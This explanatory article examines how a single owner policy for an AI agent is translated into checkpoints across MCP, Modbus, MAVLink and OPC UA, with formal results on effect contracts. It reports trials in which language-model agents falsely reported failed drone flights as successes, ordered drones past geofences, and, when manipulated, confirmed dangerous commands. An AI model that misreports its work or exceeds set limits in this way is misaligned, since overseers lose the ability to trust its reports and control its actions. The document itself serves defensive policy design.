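# Keeping One Policy Consistent When AI Agents Act Through Different Protocols

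## How one instruction to an AI agent becomes commands in several protocols

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works toward a goal by choosing actions that other software carries out. These actions can be digital, such as searching a database or filing a ticket, or physical, such as flying a drone or starting a motor. The agent acts through protocols, which are the agreed formats and rules by which two systems exchange messages. Drones, factory controllers and office software each have their own protocols, and engineers wrote several of the most common ones long before language models existed.

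A policy states what an owner intends to let an agent do, and under what conditions. Each condition is a restriction. Owners think in terms of people, places and purposes, but a pump controller receives a code and a few numbers, so somebody has to restate the policy for each protocol along the way. The restated policy can end up allowing an action that the owner meant to forbid.

Take a plant technician who asks an agent to inspect cooling pump 3. The agent has the use of a camera drone, a connection to the pump's controller, and a reporting tool that opens tickets for other staff. The drone takes its orders in a protocol named MAVLink. The controller uses Modbus and sits behind a gateway, a component on the path between two networks that carries messages from one to the other. The agent calls the reporting tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The plant's owner has written a policy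 with four restrictions:

- The agent may work only during the day shift.
- It may not change any plant settings.
- The drone may not leave the site.
- The report may go only to the maintenance department.

*IndustriConnect* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) starts with the example of an operator who wants to investigate a temperature excursion. This requires a reading in one industrial protocol, a confirming reading in Modbus and a status message in a third protocol. Each subtask is routine, but the interfaces are incompatible.

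### The protocols and their users

Modbus is the oldest protocol in the example, and industrial equipment has used it since 1979. *MODBUS Application Protocol Specification V1.1b* (Modbus-IDA, 2006) describes how a client sends a request and a server performs it and replies. In this example, the server is the pump's programmable logic controller (PLC), a small computer that controls industrial equipment. A request contains a one-byte function code for the kind of action, such as reading some values or writing one, followed by data such as an address and a quantity. The values are stored in numbered tables, some read-only and some writable. Each manufacturer decides what each number stands for, so the same number may hold a temperature in one pump and a speed limit in another.

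MAVLink carries messages between drones and their ground stations, and between components on board a drone. Lorenz Meier first released it in early 2009, according to MAVLink's developer guide. A drone publishes streams of data such as its position, while mission plans and configuration are sent to a specific recipient and resent if lost. The Dronecode Foundation's *MAVLink-M Work Group Announcement* (May 2026) presented a draft extension by Meier and listed authorization and identity among the areas the original design did not cover.

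A plant that sent a wheeled robot instead of a drone to the pump would probably have to work with ROS 2, the second generation of the Robot Operating System, first fully released in December 2017. Despite its name, ROS 2 is a set of software libraries. The programs on a robot use it to exchange messages over named channels, such as one for camera images and another for wheel speeds. By default, these messages travel over an older standard, the Data Distribution Service (DDS). *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) treats ROS as the interface to robots and OPC UA as the interface to PLCs. OPC UA is an industrial standard that presents a machine's data and functions as named objects.

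MCP and Agent2Agent (A2A) are far newer, and their designers had agents in mind. Anthropic proposed MCP in November 2024, and Google proposed A2A in April 2025 (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication*). MCP connects an agent to tools. A tool is a function with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that lists the arguments it accepts. A2A connects agents to one another. An agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents use the card to hand it work. If the maintenance department had its own agent for scheduling repairs, the inspection agent could pass it the findings over A2A.

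Both protocols have spread quickly. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits in its July 2026 release announcement. Downloads overstate use because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 950 MCP servers in Claude's directory. More than 150 organizations supported A2A by April 2026, with production use in supply chains, finance, insurance and IT operations, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) adds that Huawei uses A2A to connect its phone assistant with the agents inside apps. All these figures come from organizations with a stake in the protocols.

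Agents also control machinery, though mostly in trials. In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026) let agents run a simulated factory, modelled on a real demonstration line, through MCP tools and OPC UA. Xavier and colleagues ran 870 tests of MCP adapters for Modbus and two other industrial protocols, all against software stand-ins on a local computer. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) connected MCP to MAVLink and scored 1,037 flights commanded by language models. Only 27 used real aircraft, inside netted cages, with a safety pilot holding a kill switch. *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (2025) explores natural-language control of industrial machines over OPC UA.

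### From the request to the physical effect

The technician types a request to inspect cooling pump 3 and tell maintenance about any fault. The text goes first to the host, the application that runs the agent. The host adds the earlier conversation, its standing instructions and a list of available tools, then sends all of it to the language model, according to *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025).

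The model answers with a plan, or the first step of one: read the pump's temperature and vibration, photograph it from the air, and file a ticket. It writes the plan with very little information about the equipment. In Köhle and colleagues' factory, the agent has each tool's name, description and schema, but only the MCP server has the machine's network address and the details of its native functions. This lets engineers replace a machine without rewriting the agent, but it also means the agent can't see the final command its request will produce.

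So far, nothing outside the host has changed. The host now finds a tool request in the model's output and passes it to an MCP client. The client sends the matching server a structured message with the tool's name and arguments, such as a pump number and the quantity to read.

The server is a translation layer, which turns a request or a policy from one protocol's terms into another's. The pump's server looks up which register holds the vibration reading and composes a Modbus read request. The gateway then carries the request from the plant's Ethernet network to the controller's serial line. A second server turns "fly to pump 3" into coordinates and a MAVLink command, and a third opens the ticket through the reporting system's interface. *Beyond Formal Semantics for Capabilities and Skills* (2025) proposes the same kind of wrapper around OPC UA, ROS 2 or ordinary web interfaces in manufacturing.

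Next the device accepts or rejects the command. Under the Modbus specification, a controller checks in order whether it supports the function code, whether the address is valid and whether the value is valid, and it returns an error code if a check fails. These checks cover the form of the request, but not the time, the sender or the purpose of the job.

The last stage is the effect, which is what an action changes or reveals in the world. A command does not always produce its intended effect. Ramos Silva and Burke compared each model's closing report with flight records and found that models had reported 62 of 124 failed flights as successes. In 23 of these cases, the drone server had returned a true message that reads like a report of completion, most often the word "success", which it sent after a movement command was accepted but before the aircraft had moved. Köhle and colleagues describe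 silent faults in factory machines, where a function reports success but nothing physical happens. The owner of pump 3 cares about effects, such as a changed setting, a drone beyond the fence or a report in the wrong inbox, but the messages that lead to them contain only commands.

### Where a checkpoint could sit

A checkpoint, which security engineers call a policy enforcement point, is a component that allows or refuses requests according to policy. Every stage of the path can have one, but the information available differs by stage.

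| Position | Information available there | Information usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Host, before a tool call leaves | The technician's request, the steps so far, the tool's name and arguments | The native command that the server will compose |
| Network gateway for MCP traffic | The tool's name, its arguments, the sender's credentials | The conversation, the state of the device |
| Tool server | The arguments, the native command, the state of the device | The conversation, calls to other servers |
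| Modbus gateway or drone link | A function code with address and value, or a MAVLink command | The technician, the agent's task |
| Controller or autopilot | The native command, the device's own sensor readings | The technician, the agent's task |

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) assigns security policy and user consent to the host. It also keeps servers from reading the whole conversation or one another's exchanges. This helps privacy, but if an agent controls both a drone and a pump, a policy checkpoint in the drone's server has no record of what the agent has just done to the pump.

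A checkpoint may also ignore information it can access. In the July 2026 version of MCP, a message header carries the tool's name so that a gateway can route and authorize calls without parsing the body, as the Model Context Protocol project explains. The arguments stay in the body. A gateway that inspected only headers could detect that the agent was filing a ticket but could not identify the recipient, on whom the restriction on the report depends.

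Some restrictions are easier to check nearer the device, where the request has become concrete. Ramos Silva and Burke's server compared every target with a geofence, a boundary that the drone may not cross. In 62 simulated trials, a model ordered the drone beyond the geofence, and the server refused every such command. The server also fails closed, meaning that it refuses any request it cannot check. Its confirmation step was less reliable because it asked the model, rather than a person, to confirm dangerous commands, and a manipulated model did so. The geofence check also does not cover commands from another program with its own MAVLink connection to the drone, because those commands bypass the server.

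### Who is asking, and what they may do

Authorization determines what someone may do after authentication has established who they are. For example, a badge at the plant gate authenticates the person who carries it, and a separate rule governs whether that person may enter the pump house.

Agents complicate the first matter, because the technician, the agent and the program that finally delivers the message are different parties, and they complicate the second even more. *Agentic Communication Networks* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that knowing which agent started an interaction does not establish whether it may perform the action. The agent may act on authority delegated by a person or another agent, and that authority can have limits of task, time, location or resource, such as the day shift and the site boundary. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*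 (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that a tool's description in MCP explains what the tool does and how to call it, but does not guarantee that a given call is authorized.

An ordinary Modbus request consists of a device address, a function code, data and an error check, with no field for the sender's identity or role. The secure variant in the Modbus Organization's *Modbus Security* (2018) uses digital certificates to identify client and server. An extension in the certificate carries the client's role, which the receiving side can use to authorize the request. *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* (2026) reports that adoption remains limited, which it finds understandable given how long industrial control systems stay in service. Even with the secure variant, the receiving side would need a further rule to restrict a role such as "inspector" to the day shift.

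### Why agents make an old problem harder

Engineers have connected incompatible machines for decades. They conventionally write the sequence of commands in advance, such as reading certain registers, flying a route and sending a form, so someone can check each command against the policy before the system starts. An AI agent composes its sequence while it works and may compose a different one the next time. Ramos Silva and Burke repeated 17 drone trials that had passed, and 14 passed again.

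This variability comes with the ability to adapt, which makes agents useful. In one of Köhle and colleagues' tests, a conveyor segment failed without an error message, and a coordinating agent sent the goods around it in all ten runs, although nobody had programmed a response to the fault. A reviewer could not have approved each command in that detour beforehand because the sequence did not yet exist.

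Agents also combine systems that weren't designed to work together. MCP makes this easy because a host can load many servers at once. In one of the drone missions, the agent found the nearest hospital with a map service and passed the location to the drone's server. Steps that are harmless separately can together breach a policy. For example, the policy allows the agent to photograph pump 3 and file a maintenance ticket. But if the ticket system automatically copies attachments to the pump's supplier, the report leaves the department even though the drone, the agent and the ticket system have each followed their own rules.

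The semantic gap is the difference between what a policy means and what a protocol's commands and permissions can express. The owner wrote "no change to plant settings", but Modbus has function codes for writing a value and none for changing a setting. Whether a write breaks the restriction therefore depends on how the manufacturer numbered the registers. Li and colleagues propose a common intermediate format for translating between agent protocols, but accept that complete interoperability may not always be possible because some terms on the two sides are ambiguous or not equivalent. A translation can also alter the restriction without causing an error, so engineers need to test whether it preserves the policy's meaning, separately from whether the messages get through.

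## When a translated policy still means the same thing

Two versions of a policy mean the same thing if they permit the same effects under the same conditions. Comparing their wording will not show whether they do, because systems as different as a pump controller and a ticket system cannot store a policy in the same words. A policy is consistent across protocols if, on every route from the agent to a device or a recipient, the checkpoints together allow exactly what the owner intended.

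A translated policy can be stricter or looser than the original. If it is too strict, the inspection of pump 3 stops and the technician complains. If it is too loose, nobody notices until an agent uses the extra permission. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) gives an example of a loose translation. The owner's policy is to send one summary to Alice. The system turns this into a credential that lets the agent send mail, and the mail service checks only that the credential is valid. Although every step includes a check, none of them confirms that the recipient is Alice.

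The problem is older than AI agents. *Policy Hierarchies for Distributed Systems Management* (Moffett and Sloman, 1993) describes how an organization refines a general policy into more specific ones, so that one level's plan becomes the objective for the level below. It separates policies that require somebody to act from policies that give somebody the authority to act. Refinement has to preserve both, because an agent required to report a fault by opening a ticket can't do so without permission to open one. The paper assumes that managers will interpret general policies in detail, but a gateway can't use judgment, so its version of the policy has to be correct as written.

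### Effects and effect contracts

In Wei and Xiong's model, an effect is a record of an action, the resource it acts on, and any recipients or amount involved. For example, disclosing the inspection report to the maintenance desk is an effect, but calling the ticket tool is not, because the same call could disclose the report to anyone.

Before the agent starts, a trusted service issues a grant for the task. The grant lists the effects the agent may produce, called the capability set, and restrictions on when and how it may produce them. A restriction can be a required approval, an expiry time, a budget, or a rule about which sources may determine an unspecified detail, such as the recipient. The policy's meaning is the set of effects in the capability set that satisfy every restriction. Wei and Xiong call this set the denotation, written ⟦R⟧ for a policy R. An effect record has no entry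 for time, so under a restriction to the day shift, ⟦R⟧ changes with the time of day, containing the inspection of pump 3 at noon and nothing at midnight.

A checkpoint receives calls, though, and has to work out their effects. Wei and Xiong solve this with effect contracts, an idea they credit to Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. An effect contract is a signed list of everything that a call to one version of a tool could do, including to third parties. The list must contain all the call's real effects but may also contain effects that never happen, so Effects(c) ⊆ κ(c) for a call c with contract κ(c). The checkpoint allows a call only if the grant covers every effect in the contract.

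If the ticket system copies attachments to the pump's supplier, an accurate contract lists that disclosure, so the checkpoint refuses the call. An ordinary permission to use the ticket tool would have allowed it.

A contract can depend on a call's arguments, so a ticket for the maintenance desk and a ticket for the control room can have different contracts. Some operators will certify only the tool as a whole, so its contract has to list every possible recipient, and the checkpoint refuses even the ticket for maintenance. The checkpoint also refuses any call that has no contract. Vague contracts therefore prevent the agent from doing some useful work, but they do not widen its authority.

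### The composition theorem

Suppose every tool call passes a checkpoint in the host and then a checkpoint in a network gateway. The host applies a policy R₁. The owner intends a policy R₂ for the gateway, but the gateway applies τ(R₂), which is R₂ translated into the terms that its protocol offers. Wei and Xiong's theorem has three parts:

- The two checkpoints together permit only effects in ⟦R₁⟧ ∩ ⟦τ(R₂)⟧, the overlap of what each permits.
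- ⟦τ(R₂)⟧ contains all of ⟦R₂⟧, and it contains more if the translation drops a restriction.
- If the translation preserves meaning, so that ⟦τ(R₂)⟧ = ⟦R₂⟧, the two checkpoints enforce ⟦R₁⟧ ∩ ⟦R₂⟧ and lose no restriction.

The proof starts from any effect that happens. The call that caused it passed both checkpoints. The call's contract listed the effect, and each checkpoint had confirmed that its own policy covered everything on the contract. Both policies therefore cover the effect, so it lies in their overlap.

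The claim about dropped restrictions holds because the translation keeps the whole capability set and either replaces each restriction with an equivalent one or drops it. Restrictions only remove effects, so dropping some leaves the set of allowed effects the same or larger. If the translation preserves meaning, ⟦R₂⟧ can replace ⟦τ(R₂)⟧ in the overlap. The argument extends to longer chains by adding one checkpoint at a time.

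Two details are less rigorous than the rest. As stated, the theorem makes the translated set strictly larger whenever a restriction disappears, but the proof supports this only if the lost restriction excluded something the remaining ones allow. For example, losing a ban on sending reports abroad changes nothing if another restriction already limits them to the maintenance desk. The proof also uses an earlier theorem that places every effect in the capability set, but composition needs the effect to be in the smaller set that the restrictions leave. Wei and Xiong address this gap by stipulating that a checkpoint's test also evaluates the restrictions, which makes the argument hold.

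### Six effects at pump 3

Suppose the plant keeps one capability set of six effects for all its inspection agents. The owner's restrictions leave three: reading the pump's vibration, photographing the pump from inside the site, and sending the report to the maintenance desk.

The gateway's rule language can name individual addresses, such as the maintenance desk or the control room, but not departments. It can express the ban on changing settings but not "report only to the maintenance department", so the translation drops that restriction. The gateway now permits five effects.

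The host has its own simpler rule, which forbids changes to settings and bars reports from leaving the company. This rule permits four of the gateway's five effects.

| Effect | Owner's policy | Gateway, after translation | Host | Both checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read pump 3's vibration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Photograph pump 3 from inside the site | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send the report to the maintenance desk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
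| Send the report to the control room | No | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Send the report to the pump's supplier | No | Yes | No | No |
| Change pump 3's speed limit | No | No | No | No |

Together the checkpoints permit four effects, one more than the owner intended, because neither blocks the control room. The host's rule happens to block the supplier.

Watching the agent might never reveal this. If it sends every report to maintenance for a year, its logs will look the same under the owner's policy and the looser one. Zhou and Zhang therefore want evaluations to cover the unauthorized effects that remain possible as well as what agents actually did.

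An engineer could repair the gateway by replacing "the maintenance department" with the department's current addresses. The two sets would then be equal again until the department gains or loses an address.

The owner could also have written the capability set to allow disclosure only to the maintenance department. A gateway that could not express departments would then have had to refuse the translation. The technician would have lost the report, but the control room would not have been able to receive it. In Wei and Xiong's model, dropping a restriction expands what a policy permits, while dropping a capability reduces it. Writing a condition as a capability or as a restriction therefore affects whether a bad translation blocks work or leaks information, even though the original policy means the same thing either way.

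### Where the assumptions give way

The theorem assumes that every effect goes through a checkpoint that applies the right policy. A second program with its own MAVLink connection to the drone breaks this assumption, because its commands never reach the server's geofence check. Missing authentication on remote tools also breaks it, because a checkpoint that can't identify the calling agent can't apply that agent's policy. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 measurement by Huijun Zhou and colleagues, who found that about 41% of 7,973 reachable MCP servers exposed tools without any authentication.

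Contracts also have to be true, which Wei and Xiong call the hard assumption. For a third-party service whose code outsiders can't inspect, engineers would assemble the contract from the vendor's description, observed behavior and differences between versions. A contract that leaves out an effect breaks the guarantee without an error message. Wei and Xiong propose that the service's operator, or an auditor it authorizes, sign each contract for one version of the service, and that checkpoints reject the contract if the version has changed. This does not help if someone steals the signing key. Omissions from a contract matter much more here than failures of the service, because the contract sets an upper bound on effects and doing nothing falls within it. For example, a factory function that reports success while nothing moves still keeps to its contract.

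The named capabilities must also cross the boundary unchanged. The theorem addresses only changes to the policy and assumes that both checkpoints judge the same action. It doesn't cover a translator that changes the action, such as a gateway that turns a read into a write. In that case, the host approved a read under a contract that listed only a disclosure of data, and the contract became false when the gateway changed the request.

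The model assumes that translation either preserves a restriction or drops it, but translation can also alter one. Suppose the owner's day shift runs from 6:00 to 14:00 local time and a controller interprets those times as universal time. The controller then permits some hours that the owner forbade and forbids some that the owner allowed, so the theorem's claim that translation only loosens a policy no longer holds. The overlap rule still holds because it concerns whatever the controller actually enforces.

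A set of permitted actions also doesn't limit how many times agents can take an action in total. If the owner allows one drone flight but two agents each hold a permission for one, both flights are within the permitted set and the drone can fly twice. Wei and Xiong handle such limits with a shared ledger, in which an agent must reserve its share of the allowed total before it acts.

### Policies that the next language cannot express

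The department rule was lost because the gateway's language could not express it. A language can also express every condition but combine them differently. Masoumzadeh, Narendran and Iyer (2026), in *Expressiveness and Convertibility of Rule-Based Access Control Policies*, study this for access rules in general. They treat each possible combination of true and false for the conditions a system can test as one situation, so three conditions give eight situations. A policy's meaning is the set of situations in which it permits access, which is close to Wei and Xiong's set of effects.

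Their small example is easy to adapt to the plant. Technicians and supervisors may start the pump, but nobody may start it during a safety lockout. In a language where a denial overrides a permission, three rules express this policy. They permit access in three of the eight possible combinations of technician, supervisor and lockout. A language with no denials can express the policy in two rules if it can test that a lockout is absent. One rule permits technicians when there is no lockout, and the other permits supervisors when there is no lockout. Both versions permit access in the same three situations.

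If the original three rules are copied word for word into a language that refuses by default but lets a permission override a denial, the ban has no effect. The policy then permits six situations, and in three of them the pump is under lockout. If the language also cannot test that a condition is absent, no rewriting will help, because a lockout has to take a permission away, and in such a language making one more condition true can never do that.

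Even so, a weaker language can often express a particular policy. Masoumzadeh and colleagues therefore check each policy individually, using the shape of the set of situations it permits to determine whether the target language can express it exactly.

Software can search for such differences. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) recounts how Hughes and Bultan turned policies in XACML, a standard language for access rules, into logical formulas. A solver can then check whether one policy is contained in another, meaning it permits nothing the other refuses. If each policy is contained in the other, the two are equivalent. Slaymaker and colleagues formalized the translation of role-based rules into XACML. Neither method covers the program that applies the rules.

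These methods also need a formal policy to start from, but owners write theirs in ordinary language. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), existing approaches typically leave that first translation to a language model and do not validate the result. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues tested such translations in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026). They had software translate an airline's policy several times, and each translated policy agreed with a judge on every decision that came up while the software was building it. On tasks held back for testing, ten translations scored between 0.533 and 1.000, and only three were perfect. Seven of the eight unsuccessful trials came from a single task, where the policies failed because they identified the reason for a cancellation by its wording and did not cover the wording used. Agreement on a sample of decisions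 is therefore weak evidence that two policies are equivalent, especially if the sample comes from the same runs that shaped the translation.

### What messages would have to carry

For a translation to preserve meaning, Wei and Xiong require the policy's denotation to stay the same and the labels on the data to arrive unchanged. They propose a minimum of four fields that messages should carry across each boundary:

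- **A label** records how confidential and how trustworthy the data is, and where it came from.
- **A digest of the governing clauses** is a short fingerprint of the policy text, which lets a checkpoint detect that something is missing.
- **A grant version** lets a checkpoint refuse authority that the owner has since withdrawn.
- **A sequence number** lets it reject an old message that someone sends again.

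Neither MCP nor A2A defines these fields, although both have places where signed metadata could go. An ordinary Modbus request has no field for them. If only one side of a boundary supports the fields, Wei and Xiong want the receiver to treat unlabeled material as if it carried every label it might have picked up on the way, and to release it only with explicit authorization.

The digest is of limited use for translation because it depends on the policy's exact text. Two versions with the same meaning but different vocabularies have different digests. A gateway could use the digest to detect that its clauses differ from the originals, but not whether they are equivalent. To check that, it would still need the original clauses in terms it can evaluate.

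So far the model is a specification that Wei and Xiong have not measured in deployment. Nobody has yet validated their proposed metrics at scale or established how much overhead the contracts, ledger and extra checks would add. The model's five parts cover the grant, the agent's plan, delegation to other agents, the flow of data, and the state of budgets and withdrawn permissions. Wei and Xiong compared 55 recent systems with the model and found none that covers all five. In their table, they mark operational guidance from Google DeepMind and OpenAI as touching every part, but note that it contains no formal guarantee that anyone could check.

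None of the systems in Wei and Xiong's survey carries one set of clauses from the grant to the effect across MCP, A2A, the operating system and the services behind them. This narrower finding matters more for pump 3 than the systems' failure to fill the survey's categories, which is unsurprising because Wei and Xiong drew up the categories themselves and other people built the systems.

### Secure systems that become insecure when joined

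Checkpoints in a row can only narrow what gets through, but an agent with several tools also joins systems side by side, where permissions can add up. Gong and Qian (1993), in *The Complexity and Composability of Secure Interoperation*, set two requirements for joining systems. The connection must preserve all access that each system already allowed, and it must not open any access that a system refused, even by an indirect path.

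Their example is a company merger. In a research organization, Alice supervises Bob and may read his files, but he may not read hers. In the corporation that buys it, Diana is secretary to Charles, a vice president, and may read his files. After the merger, it seems natural to let Charles read Alice's project files. If somebody also lets Bob read Diana's files, Bob can reach Alice's files through Diana and Charles. Each company's rules were secure, and each new permission looks reasonable by itself.

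Gong and Qian proved their results for very simple systems, in which every person owns one file, no two people can read each other's files, and permissions never change. Even there the difficulty varies a great deal with the question:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Is a given set of links between systems secure? | Fast to decide: the time grows at most with the cube of the number of people and files |
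| What is the largest number of proposed links that can stay without a violation? | NP-complete |
| Which secure arrangement gives the most access, direct and indirect? | NP-complete in general, fast if every system is a strict ranking and the proposed links form no loops |

The check computes everything that each person can reach in the joined system and compares it with what the original systems allowed. Finding the largest set of links that causes no violation is NP-complete, so a method that was fast in every case would also give fast solutions to a large family of hard problems. Coming within a fixed number of links of the best answer is just as hard. A fast compromise is to add links one at a time and reject any that causes a violation. The result is secure, but a link accepted early may rule out two useful ones later. According to Gong and Qian (1996), in *Computational issues in secure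 interoperation*, the problem is undecidable in a more general setting, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case.

Security is easier to check when the connections between systems form a tree, because the whole is secure exactly when each linked pair is secure. One example is a central system linked to all the others, which have no links among themselves. Checking each pair is not enough for a ring, where every link can pass its own check while the links together open a forbidden path.

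MCP's layout resembles a star with the host at the center, but the systems behind the servers may have connections of their own. If the supplier that receives the ticket system's attachments can also log in to the pump's controller for remote maintenance, the connections form a ring that the host's owner may not know about.

Gong and Qian's result for stars also covers only the rules inside each system. A rule that the supplier must not receive the drone's photographs involves two outer systems. Checking the host with the drone and then with the ticket system can miss a breach of that rule, so the owner has to check the whole path from the camera to the supplier.

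## Writing one permission in drone, industrial and software commands

The owner of pump 3 might say that the inspection agent "may inspect, may not change anything", and then limit this permission to the day shift, the site boundary and the maintenance department. An engineer who writes this policy for each protocol meets three kinds of semantic gap. Some protocols can't express a restriction at all, as Modbus can't express a time of day. Others can express it only coarsely, such as with a write permission that covers both harmless and dangerous values. Sometimes two protocols use the same term, such as "read-only", with different meanings, which is hard to notice because the translated policy looks correct.

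### Modbus: an operation and a number

Modbus looks like a good fit at first because its function codes separate reading from writing. An engineer could set the gateway in front of the pump to pass only the codes that read values. The agent could then read vibration and temperature but not raise the speed limit.

The separation has exceptions, though. One function in Modbus-IDA's specification, "Read/Write Multiple registers", reads and writes in a single request, so a gateway that sorted functions by the first word of their names would let writes through. The specification also reserves two ranges of codes for manufacturers to define, with no guarantee that any code is unique to one use, so the code alone doesn't show whether a request reads or writes. A list of permitted codes is therefore safer than a list of forbidden ones, which would not cover functions the manufacturer had added.

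Permitting only reads can also be too strict. Suppose the pump's vibration monitor takes a new measurement only after a client sets a "start measuring" bit. Setting that bit and raising the speed limit are both writes. To allow the first and forbid the second, the gateway needs rules for individual addresses, which an engineer has to write using the manufacturer's manual and the site's documents.

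A value in a read-only table may still be writable through another table. Modbus-IDA describes it as acceptable and very common for all four tables to overlay one another in a device's memory, so a client may be able to reach the same value through several functions. The numbering can also cause mistakes, because the data model counts items from 1 and the messages count from 0. Item 55 in a manual is addressed as 54 in a message, so an engineer who copies the manual's numbers into the gateway's rules protects the register after the intended one.

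Modbus cannot express the other restrictions, because an ordinary request does not include its sender, purpose or time. The gateway can use its own clock to refuse requests outside the shift, but it has no comparable way to tell whether a read is for the inspection of pump 3 or for another job.

The Modbus Organization's *MODBUS/TCP Security* (2021) describes an authorization function that a device can use to check whether the role in a secure Modbus certificate permits each request. The message format stays the same, and each product has its own rules for what a role may do. Two pumps from different manufacturers can therefore both accept an "Operator" certificate when only one lets operators change the speed limit, so an owner who writes "Operator" into both configurations may grant different permissions on each pump.

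A refusal under this scheme returns the error code for an illegal function, which a device also returns when it does not support the function. An agent that receives the error cannot tell a ban from a missing feature, and it may reasonably look for another way to get the same result.

Some industries have agreed on the roles in advance. SunSpec, an alliance of makers of solar and storage equipment, has a secure Modbus profile that also carries roles in certificates. The profile is meant to align those roles with IEC 62351-8, the standard for role-based access in power systems. This narrows what a role can mean, but only among devices that follow the profile.

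### OPC UA and IEC 61850: data with names

OPC UA calls each named value or function in a machine a node. The OPC Foundation, which publishes the standard, defines a permission as the right to execute an operation on a node, such as a read, write or call. An engineer can therefore let the agent read the vibration of pump 3 but not write the speed limit. Because the nodes are named, the engineer doesn't need a separate list of what the numbers mean.

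Permissions belong to roles, and OPC Foundation's *Well Known Roles* suggests permissions for nine standard roles. An Observer may browse, read live and historical data, and subscribe to updates, which comes close to "may inspect". An Operator may also write some live data and call some functions. An Engineer may write configuration data. However, OPC Labs' *OPC UA Well-Known Roles* criticizes the table of suggested permissions for leaving terms such as "live data" and "configuration data" undefined. One manufacturer could class the pump's speed limit as configuration data, while another classes it as live data that an Operator may write.

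If the vibration monitor needs a function call to start a measurement, the Observer role is too strict, because it allows no calls. The Supervisor role allows calls, but the suggested permissions do not specify which ones, so it may also let the monitor call functions that change the plant. An engineer can instead create a role for the site with permission to read certain nodes and call one function, because OPC UA allows permissions to be assigned to individual nodes. But OPC Foundation's *Roles* allows a server to implement all, part or none of this role-based security, so the engineer first has to find out what the pump's server supports.

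OPC UA is better than Modbus at checking who is asking. A server can restrict a role by the user's login and the application's identity, so the owner could require both the technician's account and the agent's certificate. Limiting the permission to the day shift is harder. The standard defines "access restrictions" on the circumstances in which a client may perform an operation, but these concern the security of the connection, such as whether the client must encrypt its messages, rather than the time of day. The server also grants roles when a session begins, so a session that the agent opens at 13:55 can run past the end of the shift at 14:00 unless another component closes it.

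The breaker that powers pump 3 may use IEC 61850, an international standard for substations first published in 2003. The standard defines an abstract data model that names things such as a breaker's position and keeps measurements, settings and controls in distinct categories. Separate mappings specify how different protocols carry the model's data. An owner can therefore write "read measurements, change no settings" in terms of the model. With Modbus, the owner would first have to build such a model from the site's register lists.

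Each mapping still needs its own check. In the mapping to the Manufacturing Message Specification (MMS), a client opens a connection and sends requests, and the server can tie the connection to a user and a role. Another mapping, GOOSE, sends urgent events to many devices at once without opening a connection, and the receivers react as engineers configured them to. A rule about the users of MMS connections does not cover a breaker that opens because of a GOOSE message. The sensible arrangement for an inspection agent is a read-only MMS connection and no access to the part of the network that carries GOOSE.

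### Drones have to move to inspect

MAVLink has messages that only report data, such as the drone's position and battery level. An agent limited to those messages changes nothing, but it can observe only what the drone's sensors already cover. To photograph pump 3, the agent has to start the motors, take off, fly to a point and trigger the camera, and the same commands could also fly the drone into the pump house. "Read-only" therefore has no direct equivalent for a drone, and the owner has to replace it with limits on where and how the drone may fly. A wheeled robot under ROS 2 poses a similar problem because ROS 2 permissions name message channels, not destinations.

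Some of these limits are sent in MAVLink messages. A ground station can upload a geofence as a set of coordinates, using the same procedure as for a route. Each point of a route has a position and a height. Other limits are settings in the autopilot, the onboard software that flies the drone and carries out commands. PX4 and ArduPilot, two widely used open-source autopilots, both have a setting for what happens when the drone crosses the fence. The drone may turn back or land, or the autopilot may only issue a warning.

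Enforcing "The drone may not leave the site" requires a message that defines the boundary and an autopilot setting that determines how the drone responds to it. If the autopilot is set only to warn, the drone can fly across the boundary even when the technician has uploaded the right one.

The drone's flight mode and failsafe settings also matter. The flight mode determines which commands the autopilot acts on, so a command to fly to pump 3 may work in one mode and have no effect in another. Failsafe settings determine what the drone does if it loses its radio link or its battery runs low. Owners commonly set it to return automatically to its starting point, which it normally does in a straight line. On an L-shaped site, that line can cross the neighbor's land, so the failsafe itself can break the boundary restriction.

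MAVLink also has messages that change the autopilot's settings, and the protocol has no separate permissions for flying and configuring. A program that may send any MAVLink message can therefore loosen its own limits. The drone's MCP server can separate the two by refusing requests to change settings or fences. The server would also have to enforce the day-shift restriction, because PX4's limit on flight length would still allow a twenty-minute flight at midnight.

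The two autopilots also differ in how they handle the same message, as their own documentation and MAVLink's developer guide record:

| Message | PX4 | ArduPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Change to a flight mode, given by number | Uses PX4's own numbering | Uses a different numbering, which also varies between copters and planes |
| First item of an uploaded route | The first point to fly to | The home position |
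| Route upload that breaks off partway | The old route remains | The result may mix the old and new routes |
| Return to launch | A setting selects the destination, such as home or a planned landing | A copter lands at the return point, but a plane circles over it by default |

Ground station software hides most of these differences from a human pilot. An MCP server written for one autopilot and later connected to the other would not hide them unless its author planned for both. A checkpoint that approves a mode change by its number could approve a hover on one drone and something quite different on another. A policy that allows "return to launch" at any time because it seems safe would permit a landing on one aircraft and continued circling on another.

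### MCP tools: the server's author chooses the words

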